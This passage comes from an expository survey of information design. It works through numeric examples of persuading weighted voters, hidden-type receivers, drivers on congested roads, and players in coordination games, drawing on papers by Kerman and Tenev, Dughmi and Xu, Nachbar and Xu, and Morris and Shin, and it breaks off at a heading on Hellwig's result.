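Kerman and Tenev extended the analysis to votes of unequal weight. In their main example, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve a takeover. The shareholders initially think the takeover has a one in three chance of being profitable, and they vote for it if they come to believe the chance is at least a half. Each shareholder therefore has a persuasion level of 50%, and a public message would win approval two thirds of the time.

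The largest shareholder has three votes, four others have one each, and the takeover needs four votes. Under the best private scheme, when the takeover is unprofitable, the chief executive persuades the large shareholder and one small one half the time, with each small shareholder equally likely to be chosen. The chief executive persuades all four small shareholders but not the large one 3/8 of the time, and nobody 1/8 of the time. Each shareholder therefore hears "yes" only half the time in this state, but the takeover passes 7/8 of the time. Across both states, the chief executive wins 11/12 of the time.

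Transferring a single vote can greatly change the chief executive's success rate. If one small shareholder sells to another, so that the votes are 3, 2, 1 and 1, the rate drops to 8/9. If the small shareholder sells to the largest one instead, that owner has four votes and decides alone, so private messages give no advantage and the rate is two thirds. More equal votes do not always help the chief executive. Moving from 3, 2, 1 and 1 to 2, 2, 2 and 1 lowers the rate from 8/9 to 5/6, because the person with one vote can no longer affect the outcome.

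Kerman and Tenev proved that, for sincere voters who share the same prior and preferences, public communication is optimal if and only if some voter has a veto, meaning that no proposal can pass without that voter's support. The intuition comes from the core, the set of ways to divide the value of passing the proposal so that no group could get more by acting on its own. Giving the entire value to a voter with a veto is in the core, since every group that can pass the proposal includes that voter, but if nobody has a veto, no such division exists.

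One example from politics is the United Nations Security Council, where permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. A lobbyist therefore gains nothing from talking to members separately before a substantive vote, but might gain something before a procedural one. This ignores differences in how easily members can be persuaded, which presumably matter a great deal to real lobbyists.

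When voters are strategic, public communication is still optimal if someone has a veto, but private messages don't necessarily help if no one does. In one of Kerman and Tenev's examples where they do help, three voters have six votes each, three have five each, and a proposal needs 17. Private messages succeed about 93% of the time with sincere voters and 76% with strategic ones, compared with 67% for a public message.

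### Traits the designer cannot see

In the example of the two firms with persuasion levels of 50% and 30%, the government knew which firm was which. Often the designer doesn't know. It could ask people about themselves and fit its advice to their answers, as a health agency might ask smokers about their habits before deciding what to tell them. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Li and colleagues, 2015) showed that, in a broad class of problems, tailoring advice this way does no better than a public signal.

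Suppose there is one firm, and only the firm knows whether its persuasion level is 50% or 30%. If the government offers each type the advice it would give if it could see the type, the 50% firm has a reason to lie. When it reports honestly, it gets bad advice in half of all bad states and breaks even. By claiming to be the 30% type, it gets bad advice in only 30% of bad states and earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.1 on average.

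To keep the firm honest, the government can make the 30% type's advice less useful. For instance, it can tell that type to invest in only half of good states and 15% of bad ones. Lying then earns the 50% firm just 0.05, so the government can give it bad advice in 40% of bad states without tempting it to lie. But the government could have reached exactly the same result with one public announcement that takes three forms:

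- "Strong", in 50% of good states and 15% of bad ones, which persuades both types.
- "Fair", in the other 50% of good states and 25% of bad ones, which persuades only the 50% type.
- "Weak", in the remaining 60% of bad states, which persuades neither.

The 50% type invests after "strong" or "fair", which adds up to 40% of bad states, and the 30% type invests after "strong" alone.

The general proof is based on how much each type of receiver earns from the designer's information. Suppose that acting pays the state minus a personal threshold, both between 0 and 1. If people report their thresholds honestly, their expected payoff is a convex function of the threshold, and the steepness of its slope is the probability that they act. The payoff must also lie between what they would earn with no information and with full information. Kolotilin and colleagues showed that a public signal can produce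 every convex function between these two limits. A public signal can therefore match any scheme based on reports, both in how often each type acts and in what each type earns.

The proof requires a payoff that is linear in this sense and no payments. The equivalence would fail if the designer could also charge for information. The designer's objective must also be a sum of people's choices, perhaps with some weight on their welfare. A government that needs only one of two firms to invest can still gain from private messages, because it can decide jointly what each firm hears.

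Hidden traits also give some protection to receivers who are easily persuaded. The lone firm broke even because the government knew exactly what would persuade it. When the government can't tell the two types apart, its best scheme treats both as the 30% type, and the 50% firm, which is easier to persuade, earns 0.1. For many common distributions of types, the best public signal reveals the state exactly if it is below some threshold, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the threshold. Kolotilin and colleagues compare this to a rating agency with several precise low grades and one broad top grade.

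### Finding the best scheme

A computer can often find the best private scheme quickly, even though the linear program grows fast with the number of receivers. Obedience depends only on how often each receiver hears "adopt" in each state, so there is one constraint per receiver, however many groups there are. As a result, some optimal scheme uses only about as many groups as the number of receivers times the number of states.

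The designer must then find the right groups. Dughmi and Xu proved that a computer can find the best private scheme efficiently exactly when it can efficiently solve a simpler problem. In that problem, including each person brings a bonus or a charge, and the computer picks the group that maximises the designer's payoff plus bonuses minus charges. Fast methods for solving it exist when the goal is supermodular. If only the number of adopters matters, the computer can rank people by bonus, take the best group of each size and compare these groups. Babichenko and Barman had earlier found an efficient method for goals of this kind with two states.

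Submodular goals are harder. Suppose a company wants to win over opinion leaders whose followers overlap. How much each leader adds depends on which others the company has already persuaded, so it can't judge them one at a time. Babichenko and Barman found an efficient method that gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff, up to an arbitrarily small error. They also proved that guaranteeing any better fraction is *NP-hard*, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP.

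With two states, Dughmi and Xu reach 63% using a simple scheme. In the bad state, each person hears "adopt" independently, as often as their persuasion level allows. In the earlier example with 99 people, the chance that at least one of them hears "adopt" in the bad state is 1 − (98/99)⁹⁹, or about 63%, while the best coordinated scheme always succeeds. The company can use this scheme without knowing its exact goal, as long as more adopters never hurt and the returns diminish. With many states, a scheme that ignores the goal can do far worse.

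Public schemes are hard for a different reason, because the designer has to find shared beliefs that persuade many people at once. Dughmi and Xu proved that with many states it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the best public payoff, even if the designer only wants to maximise the number of adopters. *Persuading Voters* (2019) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for choosing public messages in an election can guarantee any fraction of the best result, even with two candidates.

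Dughmi and Xu's proof recasts persuasion as a problem about networks. Each point in a network is both a receiver and a possible state, and all states are equally likely. A receiver gains 1/2 from adopting if the state is their own point, loses 1 if it is a neighbouring point, and loses a tiny amount otherwise. Two neighbours can never both want to adopt after the same message, because each one's point would have to be at least twice as likely as the other's. The adopters after any public message therefore include no two neighbours, and finding large groups like this is a famously hard problem. Private messages avoid this problem because the designer can work out the best advice for each receiver separately.

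*On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (Xu, 2019) proved that a computer can find the best public scheme efficiently for any goal if the number of states is fixed. With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and each receiver adopts either above or below some threshold. The thresholds of n receivers divide the line into at most n + 1 stretches, and no one's choice changes within a stretch, so the computer has few cases to check. With more states, the thresholds become planes that divide a larger space, but for a fixed number of states the number of pieces still grows manageably with n. For diminishing-returns goals with two states, the best public scheme is therefore easier to compute than the best private one.

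Xu also considered people who choose once, before seeing any message, whether to follow all the advice or ignore all of it, as when deciding whether to install an app. A computer can then find the best public scheme efficiently if and only if it can solve the same bonus problem as in the private case. This result depends on people committing to the advice in advance, and it would not hold if they could read each public message before deciding whether to follow it.

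## Choosing between congested roads

Unlike sincere voters and independent adopters, drivers care what others hear, because their choices are strategic substitutes. That was the case in which private messages served the government better than public ones in the investment example. Traffic researchers have worked out how large this advantage can be and when private messages can eliminate the waste caused by selfish driving.

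### Why selfish routing wastes time

The British economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920. In the modern textbook version, many drivers travel between two towns. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes f hours if a share f of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour when half of them use it and an hour when all of them do. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and spends an hour driving.

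A *user equilibrium* is a traffic pattern in which no driver expects to save time by changing route. Each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect travel times alone, so all routes in use between the same two places must take equally long.

The *system optimum* is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time. In Pigou's example, if a share f of drivers takes the narrow road, the average time is f × f + (1 − f) × 1 hours, which is lowest when f is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the others 60, for an average of 45. Nobody is worse off than before, but the pattern can't last, because anyone on the wide road could save 30 minutes by switching. One more driver on the narrow road spends f hours there and adds f hours in total to everyone else's trips, so drivers take into account only half of the travel time they add.

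The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the total travel time at the system optimum, which here is 60 ÷ 45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it can't exceed 4/3 in any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic. Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection to the Price of Anarchy*, give a formula for roads where traffic f leads to a travel time of f^α. The price of anarchy is about 2.15 when α is 4, and it grows without limit as α rises.

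Tolls can close this gap, but information can help only if drivers are uncertain about something. If an authority privately advised half the drivers in Pigou's example to take the wide road, they would ignore the advice because they know the narrow road is at least as fast.

### Every announcement gives the same average

*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) adds uncertainty to a two-road example. Road 1 takes 2 hours plus the share of drivers on it. Road 2 takes either 1.8 − x or 1.8 + x hours, with equal odds, plus the share of drivers on it, where x is between 0 and 0.8. The authority knows which of the two applies that day, but the drivers know only the odds.

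After a public message, all drivers expect road 2 to take m hours when empty. Let f be the share of drivers on road 1. The two roads must have the same expected time, so 2 + f = m + 1 − f. This gives f = (m − 1)/2 and an expected trip of (m + 3)/2 hours.

If the authority says nothing, m is 1.8, so 40% of drivers take road 1 and the trip takes 2.4 hours. If the authority reveals the state and x is 0.8, then on bad days m is 2.6, 80% of drivers take road 1, and the trip takes 2.8 hours. On good days m is 1, everyone takes road 2, and the trip takes 2 hours. The average is still 2.4 hours.

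Partial disclosure also gives 2.4 hours. The trip time is linear in m, and no scheme can change Bayesian drivers' average belief, so the average trip is always (1.8 + 3)/2. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis prove this in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games* for one steady and one uncertain road with linear delays, as long as some drivers use each road in every state.

The authority could do better if it could give orders. Drivers' total time is 2f² − m × f + m + 1, which is lowest at f = m/4. When x is 0.8, the authority would send 65% of drivers to road 1 on bad days and 25% on good days.

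| | On road 1, bad days | On road 1, good days | Average trip, bad days | Average trip, good days | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 40% | 40% | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.4 |
| Full information | 80% | 0% | 2.80 | 2.00 | 2.4 |
| System optimum | 65% | 25% | 2.755 | 1.875 | 2.315 |

Uninformed drivers don't react to the state, while fully informed drivers react twice as much as they should, moving 80% of the traffic when moving 40% would be best. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis show that this doubling holds generally in their model. In each state, the time wasted is twice the square of the error in f. Without information, f is off by 25 percentage points on bad days and 15 on good days. With full information, it is off by 15 on bad days and 25 on good days, so both policies waste the same amount of time on average.

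### Advice that drivers want to follow

With private messages, the authority can reach an average travel time of 2.315 hours without giving orders. It recommends road 1 to a random 65% of drivers on bad days and a random 25% on good days, and road 2 to everyone else. If all drivers comply, road 1 takes 2.65 hours on bad days and 2.25 on good days, while road 2 takes 2.95 hours on bad days and 1.75 on good days.

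- A driver who gets "road 1" puts the chance of a bad day at 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.25) = 13/18, or about 72%. Road 1 has an expected time of 13/18 × 2.65 + 5/18 × 2.25 = 2.54 hours, and road 2 of 13/18 × 2.95 + 5/18 × 1.75 = 2.62.
- A driver who gets "road 2" puts the chance of a bad day at 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.75) = 7/22, or about 32%. Road 2 has an expected time of 7/22 × 2.95 + 15/22 × 1.75 = 2.13 hours, and road 1 of 2.38.

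Both kinds of driver do best by following their signals, so the scheme satisfies obedience. It saves about five minutes on a trip of two hours and 24 minutes. Drivers who get "road 1" have a longer trip, but the authority picks them at random, so the difference evens out over many days.

The scheme depends on drivers not knowing whether the day is good or bad. On a bad day, drivers on road 2 take 18 minutes longer than drivers on road 1, and they would switch if they knew. They stay because the message "road 2" usually means a good day. A public message can't have this effect, because everyone would hold the same belief and would switch roads until the two looked equally good.

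### How much uncertainty the authority needs

When x is below 0.6, some drivers would disobey the optimal recommendations. Road 2 is better on average, and the authority wants more drivers on road 1 than would choose it on their own, so a recommendation to take road 1 has to be convincing evidence that road 2 is bad.

At x = 0.6, the optimum sends 60% of drivers to road 1 on bad days and 30% on good days. A driver told to take road 1 believes the day is bad with probability 2/3. Road 1 is 0.2 hours faster on bad days and 0.4 hours slower on good days, so the two roads have the same expected travel time for this driver. With a smaller x, road 2 is less slow on bad days and being told to take road 1 is weaker evidence of a bad day, so the driver would rather take road 2.

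Below that threshold, the authority can still do well by slightly reducing the share of drivers it sends to road 1 in both states, just enough to make its advice worth following. For x = 0.4, it sends 52% and 32% instead of the ideal 55% and 35%.

| x | Any public scheme | Best private scheme | System optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 2.395 |
| 0.2 | 2.400 | 2.394 | 2.390 |
| 0.4 | 2.400 | 2.376 | 2.375 |
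| 0.6 | 2.400 | 2.350 | 2.350 |
| 0.8 | 2.400 | 2.315 | 2.315 |

At x = 0 there is nothing to hide, and private advice doesn't help. In the game of chicken, a mediator helped two drivers by keeping each uncertain about the other's move, but that doesn't work here. Suppose the road authority randomly varies the share on road 1 around the equilibrium's 40%, so that it is 0.4 + d on a given day. Road 1 is then slower than road 2 by 2d. Drivers told to take road 1 comply only if (0.4 + d) × d is zero or less on average, and drivers told to take road 2 comply only if (0.6 − d) × (−d) is. Adding 0.6 times the first expression to 0.4 times the second gives d², so the average of d² must also be zero or less, which is possible only if d is always zero. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) prove more generally that when drivers know the road conditions, correlated recommendations can only mix ordinary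 user equilibria.

The threshold of 0.6 comes from a condition that applies to any two parallel roads with linear delays. Let D be how much longer road 1 takes than road 2 on average when both are empty, and let s be the number of hours that road 2 slows down if all the traffic uses it. Private advice can reach the system optimum if and only if

variance of the difference between the empty roads' times ≥ D × (2s − D),

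and the same holds with the roads swapped. In the example, D is 0.2 and s is 1, so the variance, which is x², must be at least 0.36. The condition assumes that the optimum uses both roads in every state.

Let g be road 1's travel time minus road 2's when both are empty. At the optimum, this difference is halved. With both slopes equal to 1, the share of drivers on road 1 is (2 − g)/4, so drivers told to take road 1 comply if the average of (2 − g) × g is zero or less. The average of g is D, and the average of g² is D² plus the variance of g, which gives the condition.

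If the roads are equally good on average, D is zero and any amount of uncertainty is enough, because a driver with no preference will act on the slightest hint. If one road is usually better, the authority needs information important enough to outweigh that advantage. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023) conclude in *Information Design in Bayesian Routing Games* that uncertainty benefits the system because it gives the authority more scope to influence drivers. They also show that equal averages may not be enough if the roads' sensitivity to traffic also varies with the state, as when an accident both lengthens the trip and removes a lane.

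Tavafoghi and Teneketzis split the waste in their model into two parts, D²/8 from selfish choices and the variance divided by 8 from not knowing the state. In the example with x = 0.8, these are 0.005 and 0.08 hours. Nearly all of the five-minute saving comes from matching traffic to the day's conditions, and almost none from changing the average number of drivers.

### The most that secrecy can save

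Nachbar and Xu prove that the price of anarchy limits how much private messages can improve on public ones. Let r be the highest price of anarchy in any state when drivers know the state. Full disclosure produces the user equilibrium in each state, where drivers' average time is at most r times the system optimum. Full disclosure is itself a public scheme, so the best public scheme's average time is at most r times the average of the system optima. Drivers' average time can't be lower than that average however they behave, so the best public scheme takes at most r times as long as any private scheme.

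In the two-road example with x = 0.8, the price of anarchy is about 1.02 on bad days and 1.07 on good days. The average trip takes 1.04 times as long under the best public scheme as under the private one, which is within the limit of 1.07. With linear delays, r is never more than 4/3, so private messages can't shorten the average trip by more than a quarter compared with the best public scheme. The proof holds for any game in which players minimise costs and the designer minimises their sum. The limit applies only to comparisons with the best public scheme or full disclosure, because giving no information can be worse than private messages by any factor.

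Nachbar and Xu also show that private messages can reach the limit. Their example has three roads, one of which always takes an hour. Of the other two, one takes 2 hours and the other takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers on it. A coin toss that only the authority sees determines which is which.

After any public message, drivers join the more promising of the two uncertain roads until it looks no better than the steady road, or until they are all on it. Either way, the average trip takes an hour. If drivers know for certain which road is good, they all take it, as in Pigou's example.

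The private scheme tells a random half of the drivers which road is good and tells the other half nothing. The informed drivers take the good road, which takes them 30 minutes. The uninformed drivers take the steady road, which takes an hour, because each uncertain road has an expected time of (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 hours. The average is 45 minutes, which is the system optimum. Under any public scheme the average is an hour, 4/3 as long, so the private scheme leaves no driver worse off. If the informed drivers told the rest which road was good, everyone's trip would take an hour.

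When delays rise more steeply with traffic, the authority should inform more people, and the gain from informing them privately is larger. If the travel time on the good road is f to the power 4, where f is the traffic on it, the best share of people to inform is about 67%, and total travel time under public schemes is 2.15 times that under the private one.

Informing a random share of drivers also works quite well in the example of Ambrogio and colleagues. If x is 0.8 and the authority tells 40% of drivers the state, those drivers take road 1 on bad days and road 2 on good ones. The others split so that the two roads are equally good on average. In total, 60% of drivers take road 1 on bad days and 20% on good days, and the average trip takes 2.32 hours, only 0.005 hours more than the optimum. If the authority informed 80% or more, the average trip would take 2.4 hours, as under full disclosure.

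Drivers who agree in advance to follow all the advice can gain even more. Nachbar and Xu give an example where the best obedient private scheme is full disclosure, and the average trip takes an hour. Easing the congestion would require sending some drivers to a slower road, and those drivers could save time by ignoring the advice. If drivers had to choose between following all the advice and none of it, they would follow it all, and the average trip would drop to 45 minutes. The price of anarchy also limits this gain.

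### When telling everyone makes traffic worse

Das, Kamenica and Mirka were the first to treat traffic information as a design problem, according to Cianfanelli and colleagues. Their paper *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, a reprint of a 2017 conference paper) uses examples to show that full disclosure and other public signals generally fall short of the best outcome, and that private information is preferable.

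In the linear example, full disclosure doesn't change the average trip time. It makes the average trip longer if the steady road slows down at an increasing rate as it fills. Suppose road 1 takes 2 + f² hours instead of 2 + f, and x is 0.8. If the authority says nothing, 52% of drivers take road 1 and the average trip is about 2.28 hours. If it reveals the state, the trip takes 2.74 hours on bad days and 2 hours on good ones, or 2.37 on average.

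Under any public scheme, all drivers expect the same travel time as on the steady road, and disclosure makes traffic on that road fluctuate. Busy days add more delay than quiet days remove. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis prove that the best public policy is to disclose nothing when the steady road's equilibrium delay curves upwards as a function of the expected difference between the roads, and to disclose everything when it curves downwards. If the delay curves upwards in some places and downwards in others, partial disclosure may be best.

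The layout of the roads can also make disclosure harmful. In another of Nachbar and Xu's examples, half the drivers start in a town with a direct road to the destination, and the travel time in hours equals the share of all drivers using that road. The other half start in a second town with their own road, which always takes an hour. Two lanes lead from the second town to the first. One takes no time and the other takes 2 hours, and drivers don't know which is which. A driver who picks a lane blindly would spend an hour on average just reaching the first town, so everyone in the second town uses their own road. The average trip is 45 minutes. If the authority reveals which lane is fast, all drivers from the second town take it and join the first town's road, and every trip takes an hour. Disclosure raises average travel time by a third, and the drivers from the second town gain nothing.

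Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) show in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that information can hurt even the people who receive it. In Braess' paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, adding a road to a network can make everyone's trip longer. In the informational version, one group of drivers learns about an existing road, perhaps from a navigation app, and their own trips can get longer.

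In one of their examples, drivers can reach their destination on a motorway or by a two-stage route through a village. There are two roads into the village and two out of it:

| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Motorway | flow |
| A, into the village | half the flow |
| B, into the village | 3/4 + flow |
| C, out of the village | 4/3 × flow |
| D, out of the village | 2 |

One group of 3.25 drivers (in thousands, say) knows only B, C and the motorway. A second group of 1 knows only A, D and the motorway. At first, the larger group splits, with 0.75 driving through the village and 2.5 taking the motorway. The smaller group all drive through the village, and every trip takes 2.5 units of time.

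Then the larger group learns about road A. Its drivers who go through the village now use A instead of B, and their number rises from 0.75 to 1.5. This slows traffic on A, so the smaller group moves to the motorway. Traffic doubles on road C and rises from 2.5 to 2.75 on the motorway, and every trip takes 2.75. All drivers are 10% worse off, including those who learned about the new road.

Acemoglu and colleagues identified exactly which networks are immune to the paradox. A network is simple if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses, as with any set of parallel roads. Drivers who learn about more roads can never end up worse off if the network is simple or consists of simple networks joined end to end. The village without the motorway would be immune, since it is two pairs of parallel roads in a row. In every other kind of network, some combination of road speeds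 and drivers' knowledge produces the paradox. Few real road networks are immune, so the paradox is hard to rule out in practice, but the theorem shows only that harm is possible for some travel times, not how often it occurs. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that differences in what drivers know don't raise the worst-case price of anarchy.

Real drivers may also need time to adjust. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which informing everyone made traffic less efficient early on but helped in the long run.

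### More roads and shared roads

With two parallel roads that are equally good on average, private advice always reaches the system optimum in the linear model. With three or more, Ambrogio and colleagues could guarantee this only if the roads' delays are also uncorrelated.

Suppose that rain affects roads 1 and 2 but not road 3, and that wet and dry days are equally likely. When empty, road 1 takes 1.6 hours on dry days and 2.4 on wet ones, road 2 takes 1.4 and 2.6, and road 3 always takes 2. Each road takes x hours longer when a share x of drivers uses it. The optimum, which minimizes average travel time, sends 37% of drivers to road 1 on dry days and 30% on wet days. A driver who is told to take road 1 therefore believes there is a 55% chance that the day is dry. If the other drivers follow the optimum, road 2 is 0.1 hours faster than road 1 on dry days and 0.1 hours slower on wet days.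 Because the day is more likely to be dry, the driver switches to road 2, so the optimum cannot be achieved.

The same thing happens whenever the weather affects road 2 more than road 1, but less than twice as much. If it affects road 2 more than twice as much, the optimum puts more drivers on road 1 on wet days, because road 2 is so bad that some of its traffic has to move to road 1. A driver told to take road 1 then has reason to expect rain and would rather take road 3.

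Drivers may also ignore a recommendation when delays on two roads move in opposite directions. *Information design for congestion minimization in transportation networks* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2024) includes an example in which road 1 is steady, and road 3 gets faster whenever road 2 gets slower. If all three roads are equally sensitive to traffic, drivers told to take road 1 comply only if the changes on roads 2 and 3 are exactly the same size. If road 3 changes more, the scheme that minimizes congestion sends extra drivers to road 1 on days when road 3 is very slow, which are also the days when road 2 is fast. A driver who knows the scheme can work this out and takes road 2 instead.

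Networks in which routes share roads are harder still, even if only one road is uncertain and all routes are equally good on average. Ambrogio and colleagues give an example with four routes. Route 1 shares its first road with route 2, and route 2 shares its last road with route 3. If the middle of route 3 becomes slower, fewer drivers should use route 3, which frees up the last road for route 2. More drivers should then take route 2, which crowds the first road, so fewer should take route 1. In the optimum, more drivers therefore take route 1 when route 3 is fast. A driver who is told to take route 1 can infer that route 3 is more likely to be fast, and so has reason to prefer route 3.

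In larger networks, many different assignments of drivers to routes can produce the same traffic on every road. The authority must then check whether drivers would obey any of them, and it may also need to randomise how many drivers get each recommendation. Ambrogio and colleagues leave that problem open. Their results also cover only whether advice reaches the optimum, while the table of private schemes shows that advice can come very close without reaching it.

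Drivers who make the same trip every day also learn from experience. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis simulate two days in which the uncertain road's condition on the first day helps predict its condition on the second. If drivers learn only from the authority's advice, the authority does as well as in the one-day model. If those who take the uncertain road see its condition for themselves, the authority does worse, because drivers have a reason to try that road on the first day against its advice. In some cases the authority's best option is to promise full disclosure on the second day, so that nobody gains by experimenting on the first.

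## Coordination games and Hellwig's result

Unlike drivers, who gain by choosing roads that others avoid, traders selling a weak currency gain by doing what other traders do, and so do shops that open in a run-down street. The traders' and shops' choices are strategic complements, as in the investment example, where a public announcement served the government better than private advice. Public signals influence people more in these games because people learn from them about one another as well as about the state. Public signals can also make behaviour harder to predict, and the economist Christian Hellwig proved a theorem about when this happens.

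### How much weight people give each signal

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study a large population in which each person picks a number. Everyone wants their number to be close to the state and, with strength r, to other people's numbers. The best choice is (1 − r) times a person's estimate of the state plus r times their estimate of the average choice.

Everyone sees a public signal y with precision a, and each person also sees a private signal x with precision b. *Precision* is one divided by the variance of a signal's error. A person who cared only about the state would choose (a × y + b × x) ÷ (a + b). In equilibrium, people choose

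(a × y + (1 − r) × b × x) ÷ (a + (1 − r) × b).

To see why, suppose that everyone else gives weight k to their private signal and 1 − k to the public one. I can't see their private signals, but my best guess of each is my estimate of the state. My estimate of the average choice is therefore k times my estimate of the state plus (1 − k) × y. Substituting this into the rule for the best choice gives my private signal a weight of (1 − r + r × k) × b ÷ (a + b). In equilibrium this weight must equal k, and solving for k gives the formula.

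Suppose the signals are equally precise, the public one is 10 and mine is 16. I estimate the state at 13. I also expect other people's private signals to average 13, so I expect their estimates to average 11.5, closer to the public signal than mine. If r is 0.5 and the others simply choose their estimates, my best choice is 12.25. But the others reason the same way and also move towards 10, so my choice settles at 12.

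In the lecture notes *Public vs. Private Information*, Koeppl (2014) points out that a negative r makes the choices strategic substitutes. The formula still holds, and people then move their choices away from those they expect others to make.

| r | Weight on public signal | Weight on private signal | Choice if y = 10 and x = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (substitutes) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 14 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 13 |
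| 0.5 (complements) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 12 |
| 0.75 (strong complements) | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11.2 |

When a public and a private signal are equally precise, people who want to match each other respond more to the public one, and people who want to differ respond more to the private one. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find in a wider class of games that complementarity makes choices more sensitive to public information and their total more volatile.

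A signal that moves people more isn't always better for them. In Morris and Shin's model, others' losses cancel any gain from matching the crowd, so total welfare depends only on how close choices are to the state. The error in a public signal pushes everyone the same way, and people give that signal more weight than its accuracy justifies. Suppose r, the weight people put on matching others, is 0.75 and the private precision is 1. With no public signal, the average squared distance from the state is 1. A public signal with precision 0.125 raises it to 1.33. At precision 0.5 it is back to 1, and at precision 1 it falls to 0.68. More precise private signals always raise welfare in this model.

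*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) recounts Lars Svensson's objection that this harm is unlikely in practice. It occurs only if public information is less precise than private information, but the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts have had smaller errors than commercial ones. The harm also depends on the payoffs. When Michael Woodford changed the model so that society benefits when people coordinate, more precise public information always raised welfare.

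An authority may also care only about the average choice. Private errors tend to cancel out in the average, but the public error remains because everyone shares it. With 100 people and equally precise signals, an authority that wants the average to match the state wants people to put 100/101 of the weight on their private signals, whereas people with a motive to coordinate put more weight on the public signal.

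### Why private noise leaves one equilibrium

Everyone in this model picks a number, and there is always a single equilibrium, but games with yes-or-no choices can have several. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) illustrates this with an example from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Two firms each decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other firm invests too, and θ − 1 if it doesn't.

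If both firms know θ, both stay out when it is below 0 and both invest when it is above 1. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out. At θ = 0.4, for example, a firm earns 0.4 if both invest and loses 0.6 if it invests alone, so each does best by matching the other. An accurate public announcement of θ doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs.

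Now suppose that each firm privately sees θ plus its own random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and knows nothing else about θ. A firm with a signal below 0 stays out whatever the other does. A firm with a signal below 0.32 should then stay out too, because even if its rival invests at every signal above 0, the rival is too likely to get a signal below 0 and stay out. Once both firms know this, a firm with a signal below 0.44 should also stay out, then one below 0.48, and so on towards 0.5.

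The same argument works downwards from 1, where a firm invests regardless of what the other does, and it also stops at 0.5. In the only equilibrium, each firm invests when its signal is above 0.5. A firm with a signal of exactly 0.5 thinks its rival is equally likely to have a higher or lower signal, so it expects to earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from investing.

The cutoff doesn't depend on the size of the errors. If their standard deviation is 0.001, each firm knows θ almost exactly but still can't tell which firm has the higher signal. Economists call games like this *global games*. The outcome is predictable but often poor. When θ is 0.3 and the errors are small, both firms almost certainly stay out, although each would earn 0.3 if both invested.

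### Adding a public signal

People usually have both private and public information. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination*, describe a project that many people can join. Joining costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and returns 1 if the share who join is at least θ and 0 otherwise. If everyone knows that θ is between 0 and 1, everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria.

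Suppose instead that people have a public estimate y of θ, with precision a, and private signals with precision b. They join if their private signal is below some cutoff x*, and the project succeeds if θ is no higher than some θ*. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. An equilibrium must satisfy two conditions:

- When θ equals θ*, just enough people join, so Φ(√b × (x* − θ*)) = θ*.
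- A person with signal x* breaks even, so their probability of success equals c. Their estimate of θ is m = (a × y + b × x*) ÷ (a + b), with precision a + b, which gives Φ(√(a + b) × (θ* − m)) = c.

Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, solve the same pair of equations for an attack on a currency. Solving the first for x* and substituting it into the second gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (a ÷ √b) × θ* = a number that depends on a, b, c and y, but not on θ*.

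As θ* goes from 0 to 1, Φ⁻¹(θ*) rises from minus infinity to plus infinity. Its slope is lowest at θ* = 1/2, where it equals √(2π), about 2.51. If a ÷ √b is at most √(2π), the left side never falls, so there is exactly one solution. If a ÷ √b is larger, the left side falls over a middle stretch, and some values of y give three solutions. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every value of the public signal if and only if a² ≤ 2πb.

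For example, suppose c and y are both 0.5 and the public signal's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a is 100 and a² is 10,000. If the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.025, b is 1,600 and 2πb is about 10,053. The condition narrowly holds, and the project succeeds only if it needs at most half of the people.

If the private errors are twice as large, b is 400 and 2πb is only 2,513. There are now three equilibria, with θ* at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. A project that probably needs about half the people almost always succeeds in one of them and almost always fails in another, even though what people know about the project, including the public signal, is the same in both.

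Public signals have a large effect even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the public signal y gets less than 4% of the weight in anyone's estimate of θ. If y is 0.4, the project succeeds whenever it needs at most 77% of people to join, but if y is 0.6, that threshold falls to 23%. Someone whose private signal is 0.5 joins when y is 0.4 and stays out when it is 0.6, mainly because of what they expect others to do.

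Morris and Shin call this extra influence the *publicity multiplier*. As evidence, they cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Advertisers of products that people buy partly because others do, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, paid more per viewer to reach a huge shared audience, while advertisers of products like batteries did not.

### What Hellwig proved

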